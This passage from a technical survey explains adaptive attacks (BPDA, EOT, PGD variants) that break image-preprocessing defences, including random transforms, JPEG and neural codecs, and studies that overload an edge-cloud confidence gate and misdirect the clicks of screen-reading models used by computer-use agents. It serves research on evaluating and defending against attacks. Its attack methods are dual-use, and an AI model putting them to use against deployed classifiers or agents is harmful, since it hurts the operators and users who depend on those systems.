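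Many filters don't meet that condition, but the attack still works because the errors average out. The eight levels of Guo and colleagues' bit-depth filter are about 36 brightness steps apart, so rounding can move a value by 18. If an attacker brightens every value by 8, the guarantee is useless. But if the values are spread evenly between the rounding points, about 22% cross one and jump by 36, and the rest don't move. The average change is therefore 8, the same as under the identity. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has about 150,000 values, so the average can matter far more than the error in any one value.

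The differentiable stand-in for the filter belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack either failed completely or became many times weaker, depending on the defence. An attack that never runs the real filter may find weaknesses that only the stand-in has. Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG avoided this problem, probably because it approximated the real codec so closely.

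### When the identity fails

The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows that BPDA with the identity can fail even when the filter $t$ leaves the clean input unchanged. There, $t$ replaces both pixels of the clean input $(0.5, 0.5)$ with their mean, 0.5. BPDA with the identity passes back the gradient $(3, -2)$, so each step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount. The mean stays at 0.5, so the filtered image doesn't change and the pipeline's score stays at +0.04 for as long as the attack runs. Darkening both pixels by 0.05 would make the pipeline misclassify the image.

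So the identity approximation requires $t(x)$ to be close to $x$ on clean images and the filter to preserve enough of the attacker's changes for the gradient to remain useful. In this example, using the exact derivative of averaging solves the problem. The identity approximation is also wrong for filters that move the image's contents, such as a crop or a mirror, because it assigns the gradient to the wrong pixels.

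*Thermometer encoding*, a defence from 2018, breaks the identity in a more basic way. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The classifier's gradient then has ten entries where the image has a single value. Entry $k$ of the code is 1 when $x > k/10$, and Athalye and colleagues replaced this jump with a ramp,

$$s(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

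(According to their paper, rounding this ramp down gives the real code, but it has to be rounded up.) Under the designers' own attack, a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 model kept 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at about half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

Adding adversarial training did not make the encoding robust. The designers had reported 80% accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for a model with adversarial training and no encoding. The designers had trained their model on examples from their own weaker attack, so it had never learned to resist a strong one.

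Other filters may need a more elaborate stand-in, such as the small trained network that Räber and colleagues used for JPEG. A poor stand-in can mislead an evaluator because the failed attack looks just like robustness. In the two-pixel example, an evaluator who tried only the identity would report that an adaptive attack had failed against the averaging filter.

### Nine defences from one conference

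Athalye and colleagues attacked Guo and colleagues' filters using EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity function for JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and both methods together for total variation minimisation and quilting. The classifier was Inception v3, and each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. With the strongest filter, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had tested, a perturbation whose L2 norm is 1% of the image's. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy at that budget.

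The attack paper gives this budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in its table. The table's figure must be about right, since the pixel values of a typical photograph have a root mean square of roughly 0.5. A change of 0.005 is little more than one brightness step out of 255.

The identity works on quilting, even though quilting keeps none of the original pixels, because each new patch resembles the one it replaces. The attacker's changes to the input therefore still produce roughly the same changes in the quilted image.

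This result refutes Guo and colleagues' expectation that a missing derivative and some randomness would stop an informed attacker. It is consistent with the accuracies in their table, which were measured against an attacker unaware of the filter. Athalye and colleagues add, citing correspondence with the defence's designers, that quilting may be stronger when the attacker lacks complete information about the process.

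Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The filters were one of the nine.

| Defence | Masking | Test data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' filters | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
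| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Six of the seven defences that relied on masking were completely broken, counting PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy under attack. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. The perturbation budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors did not intend it as a defence.

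PixelDefend uses an image-generating network to move each input towards more probable images. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought that attacking the whole pipeline would be impractical because it required differentiating through a very long computation. BPDA avoided this by treating the filter as the identity function in the backward pass.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the filter would return unchanged. The real filter searches imperfectly and changed them, so this attack failed. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images. The defence's success on the other 55% depends at least partly on the filter's errors, which are a weak basis for a defence.

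The two defences without masking both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the new attacks did not reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training against one kind of attack does not make a classifier robust to other kinds.

### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list four results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

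- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Each of these signs is a case where an attack with fewer advantages beats one with more, or where an attack that should always succeed fails. Every masking defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of them. Thermometer encoding had shown one in its original paper, where adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

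Guo and colleagues also reported something close to the third sign, in that accuracy behind the quilting filter hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger. They read this as a strength of the filter. They only tested budgets up to about 8% of the image's norm, so the curve doesn't prove that the attack was failing, but it was a good reason to try a larger budget.

These signs show that an attack is performing badly, but not why. FGSM also did better than the iterative attacks on Kurakin and colleagues' printed photographs, because the attacks had ignored the printer and camera. A defence may also mask gradients without showing any of the four signs, since the list comes from cases that were already known.

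Athalye and colleagues use "adaptive attack" to mean one that starts only after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes a setting to block it, the evaluation has to start again with an attack on the new version. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence does not become more robust by making each adversarial example take ten seconds to generate instead of one.

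Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had already undergone adaptive evaluations. Some strategies worked on several defences, but none would have broken all thirteen. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each must be carefully tuned to its target. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, also concludes that researchers should design these attacks by hand. This applies to BPDA too. Running it with the identity is a sensible first attempt against a new filter, and success shows that the defence is breakable. If the attack fails, researchers should examine what the filter does to the perturbation.

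### Twelve filters before a confidence gate

Recent work shows how little effort that first attempt can take. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a system that splits image classification between a device and the cloud. A small network on the device classifies each image. If its highest probability exceeds the second highest by at least 0.72, the device answers by itself. Otherwise, it sends the image to a larger network in the cloud, which takes about 27 milliseconds per image instead of 1.3.

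The attacker wants to overload the cloud and doesn't care about the final label, so PGD narrows the gap between the two probabilities until the device sends the image to the cloud. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps, the share sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulation where half the requests came from attackers, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate cloud requests grew from about 0.17 to 1.7 seconds. This tenfold increase depends on the cloud service already being fairly busy.

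Gu and colleagues then tested twelve filter settings in front of the device's network:

- JPEG at qualities 90, 75 and 50
- bit-depth reduction to 7, 6 and 5 bits per channel
- Gaussian noise at three strengths, up to 2/255
- a median filter over three by three pixels
- random resizing and padding
- bit-depth reduction followed by a median filter

Every setting was attacked twice, once with a naive attack that ignored the filter and once with a transform-aware attack. For the noise and the random resizing, the aware attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) with eight samples per step. For JPEG, bit-depth reduction and the median filter, it used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replacing the filter with the identity on the backward pass.

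JPEG at quality 50 worked best against the naive attack, reducing the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. Random resizing and the combined filter reduced it only to 91–93%. Under the aware attack, at least 99.8% of the images went to the cloud at every setting. Repeating the aware attacks with two other random seeds changed the results by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Testing with only the naive attack would not have been badly misleading here, because even with the best filter, that attack diverted 77% of the images that the device would otherwise have handled locally. The attacker's goal is also easier than forcing a wrong label, since anything that lowers the network's confidence helps. Without a filter, even random noise of 16/255 sent 90.9% of the images to the cloud.

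The filters make the network less confident, which partly helps the attacker. On clean images, they lowered the device's accuracy from 73.1% by up to 6.1 percentage points and increased the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. No setting improved accuracy. A company that installed one of these filters would therefore pay for extra cloud work even on clean images and get no protection against an informed attacker at this attack budget.

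It is unclear whether the filters help against attacks with smaller budgets. Without a filter, PGD sent nearly every image to the cloud at 0.5/255, so the filter test, at 8/255, used sixteen times the budget the attack needed. A filter could have raised the necessary budget several times over and still failed that test. Testing the aware attacks at budgets between 0.5/255 and 8/255 would show whether any filter forces the attack to use a larger, more visible perturbation.

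DefQ, a defence for similar systems, applies quantisation, a form of rounding, to the input. Its designers had conjectured that such methods would survive adaptive attacks, and Gu and colleagues present their results as a challenge to them. The results in the twelve settings make the conjecture less likely to be true, but none of those settings included DefQ itself.

The experiments also cover only images that reach the filter as digital files. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations survive being captured by a camera, or any compression and resizing before the filter. The 99.8% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has to place a printed picture in front of the device. As an alternative to filtering images, the paper proposes one limit on the cloud work each user can cause and another on the total from all unauthenticated users. These limits work without recognising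 an attack, but at the main setting they also refused about half of the legitimate cloud requests from unauthenticated users.

### Screen-reading models and a naive test

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) tests only the naive attack, with no transform-aware attack for comparison. Its targets are models that software agents use to operate a computer. Given a screenshot and an instruction, these models return the coordinates of the point to click. They write the coordinates as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so an error in the hundreds digit moves the click much further than an error in the units digit.

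The untargeted attack computes an average click position from the predicted digit probabilities, then pushes that position away from the correct button. The targeted attack raises the probability of each digit of a chosen wrong position, with more weight on the digits that move the click furthest. Both use 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255.

Ran and Zhao then applied JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight Gaussian blur to the finished images. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models, OS-Atlas and UGround, and each model's accuracy on clean screenshots.

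| Model | Filter | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20 | 75.07 | 44.86 |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG | 79.25 | 19.61 | 4.55 |
| OS-Atlas | Blur | 80.82 | 20.92 | 3.12 |
| UGround | None | 88.29 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
| UGround | JPEG | 87.50 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| UGround | Blur | 87.66 | 13.09 | 2.25 |

These look like much better defences than the ones in front of the confidence gate, especially for UGround, where JPEG lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The filter itself may cause some of the remaining untargeted successes, because the untargeted test counts any miss as a success for the attacker. JPEG made OS-Atlas miss at least 63 of the 1,071 clean targets it had hit without the filter, about 6%.

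But the attacks did not take either filter into account, and Ran and Zhao say that their results do not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the filter. Such an attack would be easy to set up, because differentiable JPEG has existed since 2017 and a blur has an exact derivative. For a symmetric blur, backpropagation applies the same blur to the gradient, except at the image's edges. The blur in this test reduces a fine checkerboard pattern to less than 1% of its strength but leaves a change in overall brightness intact, so an attack that accounted for the blur would shift its perturbation into coarser patterns.

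How well it would work is harder to predict. In Shin and Song's experiment with an image classifier, an aware attack recovered most of the success that a naive attack lost to JPEG compression at quality 75, so a large recovery is plausible for the screen-reading models too. But steering a click onto a particular button requires the model to output several specific digits, which is harder than making a network's output less certain. *GateDrain*'s success rates therefore can't replace the missing test.

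## Defences that transform the input at random

An attacker can test an attack in advance on a filter with fixed settings, because the filter will process the final image exactly as it processed the test copies. If the filter draws new settings at random for every image, the attacker can't know in advance what the classifier will receive. Some of Guo and colleagues' filters already used a little of this randomness, and other researchers made it the main part of the defence.

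### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two random steps before an ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299 by 299 pixel photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places the resized photograph at a random position in a 331 by 331 pixel square and fills the rest with zeros. A photograph of width $s$ fits in $(332-s)^2$ positions, which gives 12,528 patterns in total. The classifier needs no retraining. With the random steps added, four networks still correctly classified at least 97.3% of the images they had classified correctly without them.

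The table shows the accuracy of one of these networks, Inception v3, in percent. The last row comes from a subset of 500 images.

| Attack optimised against | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | CW-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| 21 fixed patterns | 32.8 | 81.3 | 62.9 |

The high scores against DeepFool and CW-L2 are weak evidence, as they were for JPEG, because both attacks make minimal changes to the image. Xie and colleagues' own diagnostic test shows how easily those changes are undone. They attacked three of the four positions that a photograph can take in a frame one pixel larger, then tested the fourth, where accuracy on the DeepFool images was 97.2%. FGSM, the one-step attack, also did better than the iterative attacks, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign, although it was the only one of the three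 with a fixed perturbation budget.

The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773. Xie and colleagues recognised that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

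EOT doesn't need to sample every pattern. The error of its sampled average depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker draws, and hardly at all on the number of possible patterns. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a budget of 0.031 to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified in all ten draws. The 32.8% was measured with a larger budget, 10/255 (about 0.039). The team concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

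### A barrage of transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) used much more randomness in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defence, BaRT, chains many individually weak transformations in the hope that no single perturbation could survive so many combinations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes among the transformations. BaRT randomly chooses the operations, their order and their strengths for each image. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), there are $n!/(n-k)!$ ordered selections of $k$ operations out of $n$. Choosing five out of 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, before counting the different strengths.

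According to NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions for 57.1% of attacked images, 24 times the figure for earlier defences. Raff and colleagues used a transform-aware attack that combined EOT, with up to 40 samples, and BPDA. For the backward pass, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that those imitations were the weak point. The researchers rebuilt BaRT, because its code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their attacks all used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255, and differed only in how they passed the gradient back through the transformations. Accuracy without an attack was about 88%.

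| Backward pass | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The trained imitations did worse than treating every transformation as the identity. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, while a crop can move the contents of a 224-pixel image much further. The imitations had also learned from unaltered photographs, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. Finally, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of the whole sequence, so one bad imitation can spoil the entire gradient.

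### When EOT is not enough

Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest defence they could of this kind. They used 33 transformations and replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, including Shin and Song's version of JPEG. An automated search tuned the transformations' strengths and probabilities for robustness. Although the attacker now had exact gradients, ordinary EOT still left 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 89.04% without an attack. A new attack with three improvements reduced accuracy to 6.34% at the same budget.

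One improvement was the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for every random view and averages the results. The new attack first averages the classifier's raw outputs over $n$ views,

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x')),$$

and then maximises $\max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y$, the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. Part of the advantage follows from the formula for cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the correct class's output has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. A view with $p = 0.99$ gets a weight of 0.01 and a view with $p = 0.1$ gets 0.9, so the average mostly reflects views that the attack has already won. The new loss weights all views equally. Sitawarin and colleagues explain its success by variance: its gradients differed less from one draw to the next, and in their tests lower variance went with stronger attacks.

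The other two changes also reduce the effect of noise. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so part of the gradient flows through the block and part goes around it. The attack halves the part that goes through, because the part that goes around carries over better between views. It also keeps six running sums of past gradients, each discounting older gradients at a different rate, so that no step depends only on the latest draws. With the old loss, the running sums alone brought accuracy down to 23%, whereas the new loss and halved gradients without any running sums brought it to 51%.

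AutoAttack, the standard ensemble from the first section, did worst, leaving accuracy at 85.46%. It usually stops at the classifier's first mistake, but with a random filter that mistake may be luck. Suppose the pipeline misclassifies an image on 20% of draws. An attack that checks one draw after each of 20 steps will report success 99% of the time, although a majority vote over many draws would almost always be right. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore argues that evaluators should judge a random defence by its expected output and take enough samples to estimate it. Evaluators have typically taken only 10 to 30.

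### Plain PGD with more steps

Although ordinary EOT can be too weak for a heavily randomised defence, attacks on lightly randomised ones often don't need it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated published attacks on five random defences with EOT switched off. Their plain PGD was still transform-aware because it ran through the defence, but it used only one random draw per step. The table covers three of the five defences.

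| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' filters | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Tramèr and colleagues had broken the other two defences, and plain PGD succeeded on 96.1% and 98.4% of images after 4,000 and 40,000 steps respectively. Against resizing and padding, 200 steps can sample at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns that Xie and colleagues had thought an attacker would need to cover, or less than 2%.

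Plain PGD can average out much of the randomness because it adds up many steps, each using a fresh draw of the transform. If the steps are small, their random errors largely cancel over the run. Gao and colleagues found that the attacks needed no explicit averaging as long as they took more, smaller steps.

### Samples or steps

An attack with $K$ samples at each of $N$ steps computes $KN$ gradients. An attacker limited to 1,000 gradients could average 10 samples at each of 100 steps or take 1,000 steps with one sample each.

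Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across random draws of the transform, with a mean one tenth of its standard deviation. The gradient from a single draw then has the same sign as the mean 54% of the time, and the average of ten draws does 62% of the time.

| Plan | Expected lead of right steps over wrong ones | Random scatter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample, 1,000 steps | 80 | 32 | 2.5 |
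| 10 samples, 100 steps | 25 | 10 | 2.6 |

The two plans are about equally reliable in this model, but the model leaves out two features of a real attack. The gradient changes as the image moves, and frequent small steps follow it better, which favours 1,000 steps. But PGD also clips each pixel to the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in 16 steps, so its final value depends mainly on recent draws. Averaging ten samples per step means that ten times as many gradients influence that value. Smaller steps instead make the value depend on draws from more steps, which is probably why plain PGD needed them.

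Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one sample did as well as ten steps with five samples, with 100% success for untargeted attacks and 99.0% for targeted ones. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, 100 steps with ten samples reached 40.3% targeted success, and 1,000 steps with one sample reached 34.8%. So one sample per step is enough when the draws mostly give similar gradients, and several are better when noise dominates the gradient. Targeted attacks are more likely to need the extra samples because their goal is stricter. Using several samples per step may also be faster, because a graphics processor can compute ten samples at once but has to take the steps in order.

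### A detector that EOT attacked less well

A 2026 test seems to go further and favour leaving the randomness out. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which detects inputs unlike a classifier's training data. ROSS computes an existing detection score for 25 noisy copies of the input and combines the median with a bonus for stability. The researchers measure success by AUROC, the chance that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one (50% is guessing). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a budget of 4/255, an attack that raised scores cut one existing detector's AUROC to 24.07%, while the ROSS version of that detector kept 71.62%.

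That attack was naive because it ran ordinary PGD on the original score, without the noise or the median. Stoica and colleagues also tried EOT on ROSS itself, with five noisy samples and the same budget. This second attack was weaker and left AUROC about three percentage points higher. They cite Gao and colleagues for the view that EOT helps only when the noise is at least 0.5, whereas the noise in ROSS is 0.1.

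The citation doesn't quite fit, because Gao and colleagues included the defence in both of the attacks they compared. The naive attack may well be strong here, since a change that shifts the original score will usually shift the scores of slightly noisy copies too. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can always run the naive attack, so they should never do worse than an attacker who doesn't. A weaker EOT result therefore suggests that the EOT attack needed more work. One possible cause is that the exact gradient of a median comes from the middle copy alone, which wastes the other samples. The test also covered only one setting. The naive attack took 40 steps, but the paper does not give the number for the EOT attack, so it is unclear whether both used the same number of gradient computations.

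### Why training removes the protection

Random transformations make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so developers usually train it on transformed images until it tolerates them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training takes away the defence's benefit. In its simplest form, suppose that a classifier is perfectly invariant, meaning that for every input $x$ and every random draw $\theta$,

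$$f(t_\theta(x)) = f(x).$$

An attacked image $x+\delta$ is also an input, so

$$f(t_\theta(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta).$$

Every perturbation that fools the bare classifier therefore fools the pipeline, so the attacker can ignore $t$. This is a rare case in which a score measured on the bare classifier is also correct for the pipeline.

Real classifiers are only partly invariant, and Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect of partial invariance with a one-dimensional example. Inputs from two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, follow normal distributions with means $+1$ and $-1$ and standard deviation 1. The classifier picks the sign of $x$, and the attacker can move $x$ by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. Retraining moves the decision boundary by 1 to match, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the noise.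 The table shows the results for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and noise with standard deviation 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retraining and vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when noise is added and falls again as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The first section defines robustness as the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, and by that definition the noise never helps in this example. The noise makes the classifier get many borderline inputs wrong before any attack, and the inputs it still gets right are harder to attack.

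In experiments with up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90% but also brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Gaussian noise produced a weaker form of the same trade-off. A defence could avoid this trade-off if the classifier tolerated the randomness on natural images but not on attacked ones, and Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future designs.

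### Noisy copies at several resolutions

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a later defence, combines randomness with voting inside the network. It shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise, enlarges each copy, adds more noise and gives the network the stacked copies. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then make separate predictions. An operation called CrossMax combines their scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, does the same for each class, and then takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

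The defence was particularly persuasive because attacks with no limit on their budget produced images that looked like the target class, which is also typical of networks that really are robust. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random draws. They also applied a test that retrains the last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found such an example only 60% of the time.

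They then attacked the defence at a budget of 8/255, adding one technique at a time. The figures are percentage accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same with more steps and samples and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

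On both datasets, removing CrossMax from the optimisation helped the attack much more than first adding EOT did, so randomness was only part of the obstacle. This is an exception to the advice about BPDA in the previous section, because the attack worked better when it ran entirely on the simplified copy and the real defence was used only in the final test.

The networks came from the designers' published code and had no adversarial training. The designers had reported higher robustness for larger and adversarially trained versions, but Zhang and colleagues could not test these because they were not public.

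In the first version of the evaluation, the attack could change an image by up to ten times the limit, because it ran in several stages and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. The evaluators corrected the results, and now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

### What randomness can still do

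Random transformations do provide some protection. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence kept 29.91% accuracy under their best attack at 8/255, while an ordinary network kept none. Adding adversarial training raised the defence's accuracy to 41.30%, but adversarial training alone reached 45.30%. The gap was much wider on Imagenette, where adversarial training kept 37.10% and the random defence 6.34%. The random defence's figures may also be too high, since the attack's results took more than 1,000 steps to level off.

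Randomness helps more clearly against attackers who can only send queries, because they have to compare the system's answers to slightly different images. If the random draws move a score ten times as much as the change being tested, the attacker needs about 800 queries per image for the difference to reach two standard errors. Without randomness, one query per image is enough. Randomness hinders a white-box attacker much less, because every draw gives a gradient for all the pixels at once.

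This advantage shrinks if the attacker can work out which transformations the system uses. Gao and colleagues point out that the attacker can then average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the set. The original evaluation of BaRT did not measure the advantage because, according to *Beware the Black-Box*, it included no black-box attacks.

*Randomised smoothing* uses noise without relying on the attacker's ignorance. The developer trains a classifier on noisy images, runs it on many noisy copies of each input, often around 1,000, and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee, which holds with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The drawback is the large number of predictions needed for every image. Tramèr and colleagues broke several random defences that lacked such a principled basis, and concluded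 that adding randomness to such defences rarely helps.

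## Learned image compression

Neural codecs usually have no random parts, so an attacker can predict exactly what the classifier will receive, which a random filter would prevent. As a defence, they are supposed to discard the attacker's pattern along with most of the image data, then rebuild a clean picture from what is left. JPEG does something similar with fixed formulas, whereas a neural codec learns from photographs what to keep and how to fill in the rest.

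### From pixels to a code and back

A neural codec has three parts. The encoder $E$ is a network that turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers. The quantiser $Q$ rounds each number so that it takes few bits to store, and the decoder $D$, a second network, draws an image from the rounded numbers. As a preprocessor, the codec is

$$t(x) = D\big(Q(E(x))\big).$$

Developers train the two networks together to keep the file small and the *distortion* low. Distortion is the difference between the output and the original, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. Some developers also train for *realism*, which means that the outputs as a group should be hard to tell from real photographs. The training loss is then

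$$\mathcal{L} = \text{rate} + \lambda\,\text{distortion} - \beta\,\text{realism},$$

where the rate is the number of bits and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the other two goals.

Low distortion and realism conflict. Suppose compression discards whether a pixel in some foliage was black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. A decoder trained for low distortion outputs grey (0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.25, and many such pixels together make a blur. A realistic decoder picks black or white and is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice as high, but the result looks like leaves.

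### The case for human-aligned compression

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) argues that codecs designed for human viewers should keep the features that matter for recognition and remove adversarial noise. The paper compares JPEG at quality 25 with two neural codecs: ELIC, trained for low distortion, and HiFiC, trained for realism as well. The table shows percentage accuracy on Imagenette under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. ViT is a transformer network.

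| Codec | ResNet-50, naive | ResNet-50, aware | ViT, naive | ViT, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | – | 4.2 | – |
| JPEG | 99.3 | 30.7 | 91.6 | 12.1 |
| ELIC | 98.3 | 58.0 | 98.1 | 52.3 |
| HiFiC | 96.9 | 41.0 | 99.2 | 29.7 |

The paper reports that the transform-aware attack greatly weakened all three codecs, but concludes that the neural ones still offered meaningful protection and did better than JPEG.

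Much of that advantage seems to come from stronger compression. JPEG used 0.78 bits per pixel, while ELIC and HiFiC used about 0.15. In a similar test with iterative FGSM on the ResNet-50, raising ELIC's bitrate to 0.69 bits per pixel reduced accuracy from 54.2% to 25.5%, slightly below JPEG's 28.9%. A neural codec's real advantage is that it can compress an image heavily while keeping it recognisable. Accuracy on clean images was 98% with ELIC at 0.14 bits per pixel and 93% with JPEG at 0.35.

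### Repeated compression

*Human Aligned Compression* also recommended compressing and decompressing each image several times. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy on Imagenette was above 90% at a budget of 8/255, even though the attack differentiated through all five rounds.

Räber and the same three colleagues withdrew this claim in *Keep It Real*, first published in August 2025 and last revised that November. On ImageNet, they put 50 rounds of JPEG in front of a ResNet-50, which then classified 69.92% of clean images correctly. PGD through all 50 rounds lowered accuracy only to 67.92%. PGD through a single round, tested on the same 50-round defence, lowered it to 7.10%.

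Shin and Song's smoothed rounding, which the attack used for JPEG, shows how extra rounds of compression can nearly eliminate a gradient. The first round changes a coefficient of 2.3 to 2.027, with a slope of 0.27. Because 2.027 is so close to a whole number, the slope in the second round is only about 0.002. The chain rule multiplies the two slopes, leaving about 0.0006 of the gradient. (In practice, the other steps of JPEG shift the values slightly between rounds.) The extra rounds change the image very little, though, because most coefficients are already at a rounding point, so a perturbation that survives one round will usually survive the rest.

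### Five attacks on two codecs

*Keep It Real* also tested single rounds of several neural codecs with five main attacks:

- Naive PGD ignores the codec.
- PGD with "true" gradients differentiates through the codec and the classifier.
- BPDA with the identity treats the codec as $t(x) = x$ on the backward pass.
- BPDA with a U-Net replaces the codec on the backward pass with a network trained to imitate it.
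- The attack on the codec ignores the classifier and makes the output differ as much as possible from the input, in the hope that the damage will cause an error.

A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Räber and colleagues trained one to imitate each codec, using pairs of the codec's inputs and outputs, for 20 epochs. For each batch, they made one clean pass and three with added noise, so the network also learned how the codec treats noisy images. The earlier imitations of BaRT's random transformations were not trained with added noise.

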